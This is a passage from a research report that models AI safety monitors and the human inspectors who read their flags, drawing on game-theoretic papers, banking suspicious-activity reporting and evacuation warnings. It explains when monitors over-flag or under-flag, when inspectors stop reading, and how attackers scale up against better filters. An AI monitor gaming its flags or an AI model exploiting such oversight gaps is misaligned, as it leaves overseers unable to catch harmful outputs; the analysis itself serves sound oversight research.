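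For a monitor, this suggests that software should act on the clearest flags and people should inspect the doubtful ones. The cutoffs of 33% and 69% don't apply to monitors, because both kinds of mistake were equally bad in the experiment. If missing a harmful output is worse than stopping a harmless one, people should inspect at lower probabilities of harm.

The cutoffs also leave fewer cases for people as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced the older GPT-4o. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the model's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to the new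 model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people underused the AI's advice mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much, rather than because they trusted the AI too little. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. The drop in effort also seems to have had little effect on accuracy, except on statements that the AI considered very likely to be false.

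Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. If the AI and the radiologist are both responding to the same feature of a scan, counting this as two separate pieces of evidence makes the radiologist too sure. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in a theoretical model, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, that such double counting can make decisions worse than they would be without AI. An inspector who reads the same output as the monitor could easily make this mistake.

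### Why inspectors ignore flags

Inspectors may ignore flags because too few are right to make reading them worthwhile, because they are worn out by the number of flags, or because they wrongly believe that the monitor is inaccurate. Each reason predicts a different response when something changes.

| Change | Precision is too low | Too many flags have caused fatigue | Inspector underrates the monitor |
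|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags, same precision | No change, unless time was short | More careful reading | No change |
| Higher precision, same number of flags | More reading, once it is worthwhile | No change | No change until the inspector notices |
| Inspector learns the true precision | No change | No change | More reading, if it is worthwhile |

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used the last of these changes. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the one telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and only some participants learned how accurate it was.

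Participants who didn't know they had the worst AI got fewer answers right with it than they had alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented this loss, but telling participants the best AI's accuracy made no difference. The researchers also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be, and found that they relied too much on the weaker AIs because they overestimated their accuracy. The same design would also show whether inspectors trust a good monitor too little.

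Telling inspectors the monitor's precision is therefore an easy first step, but it won't always be enough. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study and the fact-checkers knew how accurate their AI was and still overruled it too often. The fact-checkers also needed to learn how often they themselves were wrong.

It is harder to tell whether inspectors choose to look less or can't keep their attention on the task. If they choose to look less, a larger reward for catches should help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, so observers seem to have some control over their misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence among 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The two findings are compatible,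 since people may stay focused better when more is at stake.

Rewards also matter because an employer usually bears most of the loss from inspectors' mistakes, whereas in the models, inspectors bear it themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an experiment in which people check AI-written sentences with an AI assistant's help, paid participants by the hour. An inspector paid only by the hour would earn the same for skimming as for reading carefully.

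Fatigue from volume has the least direct support in these experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were about as accurate in the second half of the main task as in the first, although they worked a little faster. The fact-checkers in the first stage also sped up after about 25 statements, with no sign of becoming less accurate. But these sessions lasted around an hour, so they are weak evidence about an analyst who reads alerts all day.

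Splitting the same flags at random between two inspectors would test whether volume affects how carefully they read, because it would halve the volume for each and leave precision unchanged. Making the monitor more selective usually changes volume and precision together, so either could be the reason if inspectors then read more carefully. To distinguish fatigue from lack of time, the experimenter could also present the flags in random order and compare accuracy early and late in the shift.

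## Why would a monitor flag more than its inspector wants to see?

A monitor can flag too much whenever its reward leaves out the cost of inspection, even if it values correct decisions exactly as its inspector does. The monitor then loses nothing by flagging a doubtful output, and the inspector may find something harmful in it. But an inspector who expects such flags has less reason to read any of them, and both sides can end up worse off than if the monitor had been selective. Heavy penalties for misses can also produce too many flags, as an economic model of banks' reports on suspicious payments predicts, while penalties for false alarms can produce too few.

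### Why the inspector can't rely on selective flagging

Ball and colleagues call a filter *semi-aligned* if its payoff counts the consumer's final decisions but not the attention they require. The filter corresponds to the monitor in the translation given earlier. In the same invented example, stopping a harmful output gains 1, letting one through loses 1, and stopping a harmless one loses 2. With an attention cost of λ = 1, the inspector examines flags only when their precision is between 12% and 88%.

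Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, and the monitor correctly classifies 70% of the harmful outputs and 70% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it finds 340 suspicious, and 70 of those are harmful. If it flags only those 340, its precision is 20.6% and the flags are worth examining. If it flags all 1,000, its precision is 10% and the inspector does best to ignore the flags.

Once the inspector relies on selective flagging, the monitor gains by flagging more. If 20.6% of flagged outputs are harmful, an inspector who examines them as closely as that precision justifies will stop 49% of the harmful ones and 1.7% of the harmless ones. Each of the monitor's 660 unsuspicious outputs has a 4.5% chance of being harmful. Sending one through the same examination brings an expected gain of 0.044 from a possible catch (4.5% × 49% × 2) and an expected loss of 0.033 from a possible mistaken stop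 (95.5% × 1.7% × 2). The monitor therefore comes out ahead by flagging any of the 660.

The table gives the payoffs per 1,000 outputs, compared with letting everything through.

| | Monitor's payoff | Attention cost | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags suspicious outputs only, inspector examines flags | 59 | 49 | 10 |
| Monitor flags everything, inspector examines flags as before | 67 | 91 | −24 |
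| Monitor flags everything, inspector ignores flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the inspector keeps reading, the monitor does better by flagging everything. The inspector then does better by not reading, and both get nothing. An inspector who foresees this won't believe the monitor will be selective. In every equilibrium of this example, the inspector acts on no flags, so all 100 harmful outputs go through, even though both sides would prefer the arrangement in the first row.

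### How accurate the monitor has to be

A more accurate monitor has less to gain from flagging unsuspicious outputs, because fewer of them are harmful. Let *r* be the chance that an unsuspicious output is harmful, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the inspector's chances of stopping a flagged output if it is harmful and if it is harmless. Flagging an unsuspicious output pays when

*r* × *s*₁ × (*b* + *c*₁) > (1 − *r*) × *s*₀ × *c*₂

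The inspector stops an output only when their belief that it is harmful reaches 1 − q_L, which is 88% here. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. By Bayes' rule, *s*₁/*s*₀ equals the odds at which the inspector stops an output, divided by the odds that a flagged output is harmful. In the example these odds are 7.4 and 0.26, so the inspector is about 28 times as likely to stop a harmful flagged output as a harmless one.

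Substituting this ratio into the inequality shows that the extra flag pays when Q is less than Λ, where

Q = [*t*₁/(1 − *t*₁)] × [*t*₀/(1 − *t*₀)]

Λ = [(*b* + *c*₁)/*c*₂] × [(1 − q_L)/q_L]

Here *t*₁ is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor recognises as harmful, and *t*₀ is the share of harmless outputs that it recognises as harmless. Q is the monitor's *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds that a suspicious output is harmful divided by the odds that an unsuspicious one is. The base rate scales both odds equally, so it cancels out. Selective flagging is credible only if Q exceeds Λ.

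In the example, *b* + *c*₁ equals *c*₂, so Λ is the odds of 88%, or about 7.4. A monitor that gets 70% of each class right has a Q of about 5.4, which is below Λ. At 80%, Q is 16 and selective flagging is an equilibrium. The monitor's payoff is then 98 per 1,000 outputs, but would fall to 65 if it flagged everything while the inspector kept examining flags as before. If the monitor is equally accurate on both classes, the break-even accuracy is about 73%.

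Ball and colleagues prove three theorems about this condition. They assume that the base rate is too low for the inspector to examine flags if the monitor flags everything, but that selective flagging brings precision into the range where the inspector does examine them. In the example, that means a base rate below 12% and a precision between 12% and 88%.

- **Theorem 5.1.** If Q is below Λ, selective flagging is strictly better for both sides than any equilibrium, but it isn't an equilibrium itself.
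- **Theorem 5.2.** If a better monitor raises Q from below Λ to above it, selective flagging becomes an equilibrium. Both sides prefer it to any other equilibrium, and both are strictly better off than in any equilibrium with the worse monitor.
- **Theorem 5.3.** Once Q is above Λ, further gains in accuracy help both sides. The monitor's payoff rises at a constant rate, while the inspector's rises at a varying one.

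In the example, going from 80% to 85% accuracy adds about 20 to the monitor's payoff per 1,000 outputs, and going from 85% to 90% adds another 20. The inspector gains 19 from the first improvement and 27 from the second.

Theorem 5.2 depends on the assumption about precision, although its statement omits it. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, a monitor with 80% accuracy would still have a Q of 16, but its precision would be 3.9%. With λ = 1, the inspector would ignore the monitor's flags, however selective the monitor was.

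### Cheaper inspection can make the problem worse

The formula for Λ implies that the monitor risks less by flagging doubtful outputs when attention takes less effort, because the inspector then looks more carefully and makes fewer mistaken stops. In the example, halving λ to 0.5 raises Λ from 7.4 to about 55. Ball and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and a monitor recognises 30% of them while wrongly suspecting 2% of the harmless ones. Its precision is 13% and its Q is 21. With λ = 1, its flags are barely worth examining and selective flagging is credible. Now suppose a tool makes flags easier to check, lowering λ to 0.5. Selective flags would be even more worth examining, but Q is now below Λ, so the monitor would flag everything. Precision would fall to 1%, and the inspector would still ignore the flags because they are worth examining only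 from 1.8%. The tool would leave both sides worse off.

This result has only been shown in a model, and it depends on the monitor being free to change what it flags. A developer who fixes the monitor's threshold and tells inspectors its precision removes that freedom. The danger seems greater when developers keep retraining a monitor on the outcomes of past inspections. If the records come from a time when inspectors read carefully, and the reward counts only whether the final decision was right, training will favour more flags. Inspectors may then stop reading because the new monitor is less precise, which developers could not have predicted from the records.

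### Banks that cry wolf

Punishing a monitor only for its misses also leads to too many flags. Banks in the United States have to file a *suspicious activity report* when a payment looks like money laundering, and government agencies use the reports to decide what to investigate. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models the bank as an informant that the government fines for failing to report laundering but never for reporting an innocent payment. In this report's terms, the bank is the monitor and the government is the inspector.

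The bank first decides whether to pay a cost *m* to examine a payment and learn, with some error, whether it is suspicious. It then decides whether to file a report, at a cost *w*. The government investigates reported and unreported payments with different amounts of effort. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine *F*. In Takáts's model, the government can commit to its investigation effort, so the over-reporting doesn't come from a lack of commitment.

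The fine has to be high enough to make the bank examine payments and low enough that it doesn't report all of them. Takáts finds that it must lie between

*F*\* = (*nw* + *m*)/(αδ*I*₀) and *F*\*\* = *w*/(β₀*I*₀)

where α is the share of payments that are laundering, δ is the chance that the bank classifies a payment correctly, and *n* is the share of payments that look suspicious. β₀ is the chance that an innocent-looking payment is laundering, and *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering that nobody reported.

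At the lower limit for the fine, examining payments and reporting the suspicious ones costs the bank as much as it saves in fines. At the upper limit, reporting an innocent-looking payment costs as much as the expected fine for not reporting it. Above that limit, the bank reports everything, so its reports carry no information.

In an invented example, 10% of payments are laundering, the bank classifies 80% of payments correctly, and examining a payment and writing a report each cost 1. If the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the fine should be between 315 and 740. In Takáts's formula, investigation effort is proportional to the probability of laundering, which gives the following results.

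| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering the government prosecutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing and reports nothing | 18.5% |
| 315 to 740 | Reports suspicious payments | 46.5% |
| Above 740 | Reports every payment | 18.5% |

An excessive fine therefore leads to no more prosecutions than no fine would. It is also worse overall, because the bank spends money examining payments and writing reports from which the government learns nothing.

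Sometimes no fine will work. If examining a payment cost 4 in the example, the lower limit would rise to 1,065, above the upper limit of 740. Any fine large enough to make the bank examine payments would also make it report them all. Takáts's remedy is a *reporting fee*, a charge for each report. A fee of 0.5 would raise the cost of a report to 1.5 and create a narrow range of workable fines, from about 1,098 to 1,110. The fee makes the bank pay for making other reports less informative each time it files an extra one. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee works by changing what each bank does.

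Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. More harmful laundering justifies more investigation, including of payments that nobody reported, so missed cases are already more likely to be discovered. If an inspector checks more of the outputs that a monitor did not flag, the same reasoning suggests a smaller penalty for each miss found.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI monitors less well than banks. Takáts assumes that the government can't learn from a short report how suspicious the bank was, and that nobody can reconstruct the bank's evidence later. But a monitor can attach a probability to each flag, and its developer can often run it again on the same output. If the monitor reports its probabilities truthfully, an inspector who receives too many flags can choose which to read first, and over-flagging does much less damage.

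### What the banking data show

Takáts tests his theory on US figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and other payments for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, said it was concerned that institutions were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

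This pattern matches the theory's prediction but is weak evidence for the theory. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in investigators' priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering, which is hard to measure, stayed about the same.

Italian banks, by contrast, seem to have reported too little before they were inspected. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after the authorities inspected them. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. If the banks had already been reporting everything worth reporting, the extra pressure should have produced mostly bad reports. This finding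 is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure helps until it passes the upper limit.

The number of reports has kept growing. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of FinCEN's next annual report, gives 4.8 million for fiscal year 2025. The 2004 total was below 700,000, although fewer kinds of business had to report then. At FinCEN's older estimate of half an hour to three hours per report, which Takáts cites, the fiscal year 2024 reports would take 2.4 million to 14 million hours of staff time.

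Ten filers submitted about 45% of the reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, so the total could change considerably if a few large institutions responded differently to penalties.

It is harder to find out how many reports are useful. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, use banks' reports in nearly all their investigations, but that would still be true if they never opened most of the reports. The IRS figure doesn't measure the share of reports that point to real crime, which would be the equivalent of a monitor's precision.

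US regulators have moved toward what Takáts recommends. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes an April 2026 proposal in which FinCEN accepts that institutions can't detect and report every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed similar changes in July, under which it would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These changes should reduce the penalty a bank expects for a single missed case. Banks wouldn't pay for poor reports, so the changes are closer to Takáts's lower fines than to his reporting fee.

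### Over-flagging in deployed AI monitors

An AI monitor can have a high false-alarm rate without flagging too much. The fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode raises far too many false alarms for a person to check, but its flags go to a second stage that costs much less than human review.

The error rates given earlier imply a Q of about 150 for the fast filter alone and about 1,200 for both stages together, although the test included too few overreaching actions for either figure to be precise.

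These values are far above the example's threshold of 7.4, but the threshold is very sensitive to the cost of attention. If λ were 0.25 and the payoffs stayed the same, Λ would be about 3,000, and the theorems would cover base rates below about 0.03%. Harmful actions could easily be that rare in ordinary use. A very accurate monitor can therefore still have a reason to flag too much if its reward doesn't account for the inspector's time.

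OpenAI's code reviewer sends its flags directly to programmers, who leave their code unchanged after about half of its comments. Even if all of those comments were wrong, the reviewer wouldn't be over-flagging as long as a programmer can dismiss a bad comment in seconds and a good one prevents a serious bug.

### When a monitor flags too little

Penalizing the monitor for false alarms corrects over-flagging, but too large a penalty makes it flag too little. If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for a catch, the monitor flags only outputs that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. With the costs in the earlier fixed-cost example, it would then not flag an output with a 30% chance of being harmful. Leaving that output unchecked has an expected loss of 30, while inspecting it would cost only 5.

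Takáts's reporting fee can also be too high. With a fine of 500 in the original banking example, the cost of a report has to be between 0.68 and 3.85. Below that range the bank reports everything, and above it the bank stops examining payments, because even a correct report costs too much to make the examination worthwhile. A developer who penalizes a monitor heavily for every flag could likewise remove its incentive to look for harmful outputs, at least where looking also has a downside for the monitor.

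Banks have under-reported in practice. Takáts lists fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank for failing to file suspicious activity reports. He also notes that individual owners often run money-transfer businesses and may have more reason than a bank's branch manager to ignore laundering. An owner who files a report can lose a customer, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

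An AI monitor is in a similar position if its developer judges it by how often it interrupts work. When a monitor pauses an agent, the delay is immediate and the user can complain about it. No one may notice a miss for months, if ever. OpenAI may well have improved its monitor for long tasks by tuning it to interrupt less. But a developer who kept tuning on interruptions alone would eventually train the monitor not to flag outputs the inspector would want to see.

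Outputs near a monitor's threshold are more useful than its average precision for judging whether it flags too much or too little. Average precision doesn't show this because it mixes obvious cases with doubtful ones. In the fixed-cost example, a flag is worth reading when the chance of harm is above 5%, provided the inspector has time and would otherwise let the output through. The monitor flags too much if fewer than 5% of its least suspicious flags are harmful, and too little if more than 5% of the outputs it almost flagged are harmful.

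## Does a more accurate monitor always help?

If the monitor shares all of the inspector's costs and the number of harmful outputs stays the same, greater accuracy never makes things worse, but it may not help. An inspector who ignores the flags gains nothing when they become slightly better. Greater accuracy can cause harm when it changes someone else's behaviour. For example, attackers may send more malicious material, and a reviewer who bears only part of the loss from a mistake may stop checking.

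### A monitor that shares every cost

The semi-aligned monitor flagged too much because its payoff did not account for the inspector's attention. Ball and colleagues also analyse a filter with exactly the same payoff as the consumer, attention included. In flagging terms, such a monitor has no reason to flag outputs that aren't worth reading. More accuracy can't hurt the pair, since an accurate monitor could always imitate a less accurate one by making mistakes on purpose. Their Theorem 4.2 gives the value of a small improvement in accuracy.

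With the same invented payoffs as before and λ = 1, the inspector examines flags only when precision is between 12% and 88%. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, and the monitor flags 60% of the harmful outputs and half of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 60 harmful and 450 harmless ones. Its precision is 11.8%, so the inspector ignores every flag. If it flagged only 45% of the harmless outputs, precision would be 12.9% and the inspector would examine flags.

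The gain is tiny at first. Going from 45% to 50% is worth nothing, going from 50% to 55% is worth about 0.2 per 1,000 outputs, and going from 55% to 60% adds another 0.9.

For a precision *p* within the range, Theorem 4.2 implies that one more catch is worth λ ln(*p*/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the lower end of the range (12% here). One fewer false alarm is worth λ ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*)].

| Precision | What the inspector does with flags | Value of one more catch | Value of one fewer false alarm |
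|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | Ignores them | 0 | 0 |
| 12.9% | Barely looks | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | Examines them | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Above 88% | Stops the outputs unread | 2 | 2 |

Near the bottom of the range, the inspector looks so briefly that they still let through most of the extra cases the monitor catches. Above 88%, the inspector follows the monitor, so each correct flag is worth the full *b* + *c*₁ and each avoided false alarm saves *c*₂.

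Besides low precision, a high rate of harmful outputs can make an improvement worthless. Suppose 30% of outputs are harmful. The inspector would then examine flags even if the monitor flagged everything, which would be worth 116 more per 1,000 outputs than letting everything through. If a monitor caught 60% of harmful outputs and left half the harmless ones unflagged, flagging selectively would be worth only 88, because the harmful outputs it missed would escape inspection. It is therefore best to flag everything, in which case the monitor's accuracy has no effect. At the same catch rate, selective flagging would be better only if the monitor left more than about 62% of harmless outputs unflagged.

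These results describe the best equilibrium available, and they assume that the inspector knows when the monitor has improved.

### An attacker who responds to a better filter

So far the share of harmful items has been fixed. Ball and colleagues also consider an attacker who chooses how many malicious items to send. This part of their analysis applies to a filter that blocks items or forwards them to a consumer, and it doesn't carry over to flagging. A malicious item that the filter forwards succeeds only if the consumer accepts it, whereas a harmful output that a monitor doesn't flag goes ahead without inspection.

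The attacker wants the consumer to accept as many malicious items as possible and loses nothing by sending them. The attacker and the filter choose their strategies at the same time. The consumer then learns the attack rate, but not the filter's strategy. The filter and the consumer share all payoffs.

Suppose the items are emails. The consumer's payoff is 1 for accepting a legitimate email, −1 for losing one, and −2 for accepting a malicious one. With λ = 1, the consumer accepts all forwarded emails unread if at most 12% are malicious.

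If the filter forwards everything and 1,000 legitimate emails arrive, the attacker can send 135 malicious ones before reaching that 12%. Up to this point the consumer accepts every email, so the attacker gains by sending more. Beyond it, the consumer examines emails and accepts one only when the chance that it is malicious has fallen to 12%. The accepted emails are therefore still 12% malicious, but the consumer accepts fewer emails as the attack grows. The consumer accepts 119 malicious emails if the attacker sends 1,000, but only 63 if the attacker sends 4,000.

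The attacker does best by sending exactly 135, and the consumer then examines nothing. The consumer incurs no attention cost in any equilibrium (Theorem 6.1), but the prospect of examination still limits the attack.

Theorem 6.2 shows how a better filter can make outcomes worse. Suppose a filter classifies 60% of malicious emails and 10% of legitimate ones as suspicious. When 135 malicious emails arrive, blocking the suspicious emails would gain 162 by stopping 81 malicious ones but lose 200 by stopping 100 legitimate ones. The filter therefore forwards everything.

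Now suppose the filter improves and recognises 95% of malicious emails, while wrongly suspecting only 5% of legitimate ones. If the attacker still sent 135, blocking would prevent a loss of 257 and cause a loss of 100, so the filter would start to block. But only one malicious email in 20 would then get through, so the attacker could send far more before forwarded mail became 12% malicious, and the attack grows until it reaches that limit again. The consumer receives the same mix of emails as before, but loses the legitimate ones that the filter blocks.

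| Filter | Malicious emails sent | Malicious emails accepted | Legitimate emails blocked | Payoff of filter and consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 60%, wrongly suspects 10% | 135 | 135 | 0 | 729 |
| Recognises 95%, wrongly suspects 5% | 2,571 | 129 | 50 | 643 |
| Recognises 99%, wrongly suspects 1% | 13,398 | 134 | 10 | 712 |

Even the attacker does slightly worse with the better filters, because fewer legitimate emails reach the consumer for the malicious ones to hide among.

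The theorem applies when the original filter is less than Λ times as likely to suspect a malicious email as a legitimate one, and the improvement is large enough. Here Λ is 7.4, and the original filter is 6 times as likely. Once the filter starts blocking, the loss is proportional to the share of legitimate emails it blocks. Recognising more malicious emails brings no benefit, because the attacker compensates. Blocking fewer legitimate emails helps, but even a filter that blocked none of them would only bring the payoff back to 729.

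The filter could also keep the 729 by committing to forward everything, no matter how accurate it became. Without that commitment, the attacker knows that an accurate filter would start blocking once it expected as few as 135 malicious emails.

Making emails easier to check works much better in this example. If λ fell to 0.5, the consumer would start examining emails when 1.8% of those forwarded were malicious. The attacker would send only 18 malicious emails, and the payoff with the original filter would rise from 729 to 963. Easier checking could backfire with a semi-aligned monitor, but this filter's objective includes the consumer's effort in paying attention.

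The harm from better filtering depends on the attacker being able to send 19 times as many emails at almost no cost. Ball and colleagues show that their results still hold when production costs are small, but large costs or a limit on volume would change them. If the attacker could send at most 500 malicious emails, only 25 would get past the filter that recognises 95%, and the payoff would be 850.

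### Better AI and less human effort

A better AI can also lead people to do less. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a manager who can leave a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices match the manager's interests more closely, but the employee can learn more about the options if they have a reason to make the effort. A manager who wants that effort is more likely to let the employee decide, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased one.

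A simplified, invented example shows how a less reliable AI can be the better choice. An AI drafts answers, and each missed mistake costs the company 100 and the reviewer 40. Checking an answer costs the reviewer 5 and always reveals any mistake. If 15% of answers are wrong, a check saves the reviewer 6 on average, which is more than it costs, so they check everything. If the AI improves and only 10% are wrong, a check saves 4, so they stop checking. The company's average loss from wrong answers then rises from zero to 10 per answer.

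The company could instead raise the reviewer's share of the loss above 50, which would make checking the better AI worthwhile for the reviewer. Keeping the AI less accurate makes sense only if changing the reviewer's incentives is harder. If just 1% of answers were wrong, a check would save the company only 1, so it wouldn't be worth the 5 the reviewer spends on it.

The same reasoning can lead people to accept an AI's answer when their own would be more accurate. *When Thinking Pays Off* makes this point in a model where solving a problem takes effort and accepting the AI's answer takes none.

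*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) compares three ways a worker can do a task: by hand, by giving it to an AI and using the result unchecked, or by giving it to an AI and checking the result. The worker chooses whichever is best for them, but the employer cares more about success than the worker does, and less about the worker's effort.

In the paper's example settings, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose doing the task costs the worker 1.2 in effort, and they can't spot the AI's mistakes.

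If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker's payoff is 3.3 from working by hand and 3.1 from using the AI, so they work by hand. If a new AI succeeds 70% of the time, the worker's payoff from using it is 3.8, so they use it. The success rate then falls from 75%, the rate by hand, to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.1 to 6.2. The AI would have to succeed about 74% of the time for the employer to gain from the change.

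The same AI can be valuable if workers are good at checking it. If a worker's best level of checking caught 58% of the new AI's mistakes, the success rate would be 83% and the employer's payoff would be 9.3. But Huang and colleagues find that a small improvement in checking ability can do harm, by leading someone to use the AI before they can check it well enough.

They show how to estimate the model with data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. With AI assistance, the clinician spent about a third less time on each case and matched the expert diagnosis in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% without it. The difference is only two cases, which is weak evidence that AI made this clinician less accurate.

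### Worse decisions can be worth the time saved

An inspector who bears every cost can also make worse decisions with a monitor and still be better off. In the earlier fixed-cost example, a miss costs 100, a mistaken stop costs 20 and an inspection costs 5. If 60 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, an inspector without a monitor inspects every output, because 6% is just above the rate at which inspection is worthwhile. This costs 5,000 and stops all 60 harmful outputs.

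Now a monitor flags 200 outputs, including 40 of the harmful ones. Only 2.5% of the remaining 800 are harmful, so the inspector stops reading them. Inspection costs 1,000 and the 20 misses cost 2,000, so the total is 2,000 lower than before. The inspector is better off, but 20 harmful outputs that they used to stop now go through.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study when AI advice lowers decision quality, not counting the effort it saves people. They assume that the effort of looking equals the average fall in some measure of uncertainty, as in rational inattention. Under this assumption, they prove that advice never lowers average decision quality when there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless.

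In the entropy example, the inspector keeps looking until the probability of harm reaches 12% or 88%. Advice can move the probability past one of these points, but it can't make the inspector stop while the probability is between them. If the inspector instead pays a fixed fee for complete information, advice can lead them to skip an inspection that would have removed all doubt.

When a case can be in any of three states, advice can lower decision quality even under rational inattention. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from treatment, 30% are at low risk and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3 if treated. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Decision quality averages 0.364 per patient, and the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 0.244.

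An AI then identifies the severely ill patients perfectly. The doctor treats all of them without further investigation and treats nobody else, because telling the other two groups apart is no longer worth the effort. Decision quality falls by 17.6% to 0.300 because the low-risk patients now go untreated. But the doctor's payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

A monitor could have a similar effect on people who review code. If it reliably found one kind of security flaw, reviewers might stop reading unflagged code and miss other flaws they used to find. Any such loss could be small. In another of the paper's examples, where advice draws attention from three important categories to a routine one, quality falls by only 0.6%.

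Advice that is informative enough improves decisions, because perfect information would let people choose correctly without investigating. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers decision quality, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. A developer who tested only a small improvement could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a large one.

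### When accuracy makes warnings credible

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an emergency evacuation in which better information has the opposite effect. An authority receives either a warning or an all-clear, which may be wrong, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only whether there is an order, and decides whether to obey. The problem arises when the authority gives less weight to the cost of leaving than the evacuee does, much as a semi-aligned monitor disregards the cost of inspection.

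As an invented example, suppose there is a real threat 10% of the time. If the evacuee stays during a threat, each side loses 100, and leaving avoids that loss. By leaving, the evacuee loses 20 and the authority loses 2. The authority also loses 1 by giving the order. The evacuee wants to leave only if the chance of a threat is at least 20%, but the authority wants them to leave whenever the chance is above 3%.

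| | Detection is 70% accurate | Detection is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threat after a warning | 20.6% | 30.8% |
| Chance of a threat after an all-clear | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| How often the authority orders an evacuation after an all-clear | 2% | Never |
| How often the evacuee obeys an order | 39% | Always |
| Share of real threats in which the evacuee leaves | 28% | 80% |

When detection is 70% accurate, the authority wants the evacuee to leave even after an all-clear. If it ordered an evacuation every time, an order would carry no information and the evacuee would stay. In equilibrium, the authority sometimes gives an order after an all-clear, and the evacuee obeys just often enough that the authority gains nothing by giving more orders. When detection is 80% accurate, an all-clear lowers the chance of a threat below 3%, so the authority no longer wants an evacuation. The evacuee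 can then trust every order, provided they know that detection has improved.

Raising the authority's cost of ordering an evacuation would also work. If an order cost it 3 instead of 1, the authority would stop ordering evacuations after an all-clear, even with 70% accuracy, and the evacuee would always obey. This resembles Takáts's reporting fee, but Rigos and colleagues prefer better detection because the extra cost of an order is pure waste.

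The general result is sounder than the paper's numerical example. In that example, with 80% accuracy, the chance of a threat before any warning is already high enough for the evacuee to leave. An order can only raise that chance, so the evacuee would always obey and the cry-wolf effect couldn't occur.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

Better detection makes threats more common in the email game, where the extra attacks cancel the benefit, but not in the evacuation game. Which game better describes a given AI monitor depends on where the harmful outputs come from. Installing a better monitor doesn't make a coding agent's ordinary mistakes more common, unless further training changes the agent. But someone who plants malicious instructions on web pages can easily plant more of them.

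Whether accuracy helps also depends on the sender's interests. The authority gives needless evacuation orders because it undervalues the evacuee's costs, and accuracy helps by removing the incentive to do so. A filter that gives full weight to all the consumer's costs has no such incentive, so accuracy can't help it in this way.

In the models of displaced effort, the outcome depends on who bears the loss from mistakes and how success is measured. If the reviewer bears the whole loss and does all the work, checking less usually leaves them better off, even when decisions get worse. Chen and colleagues prove that this always holds under the entropy cost, but they also give an example with a different attention cost in which advice lowers both decision quality and the payoff net of effort. If the employer bears most of the loss, the reviewer may save an hour of work while causing the employer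 a much larger loss.

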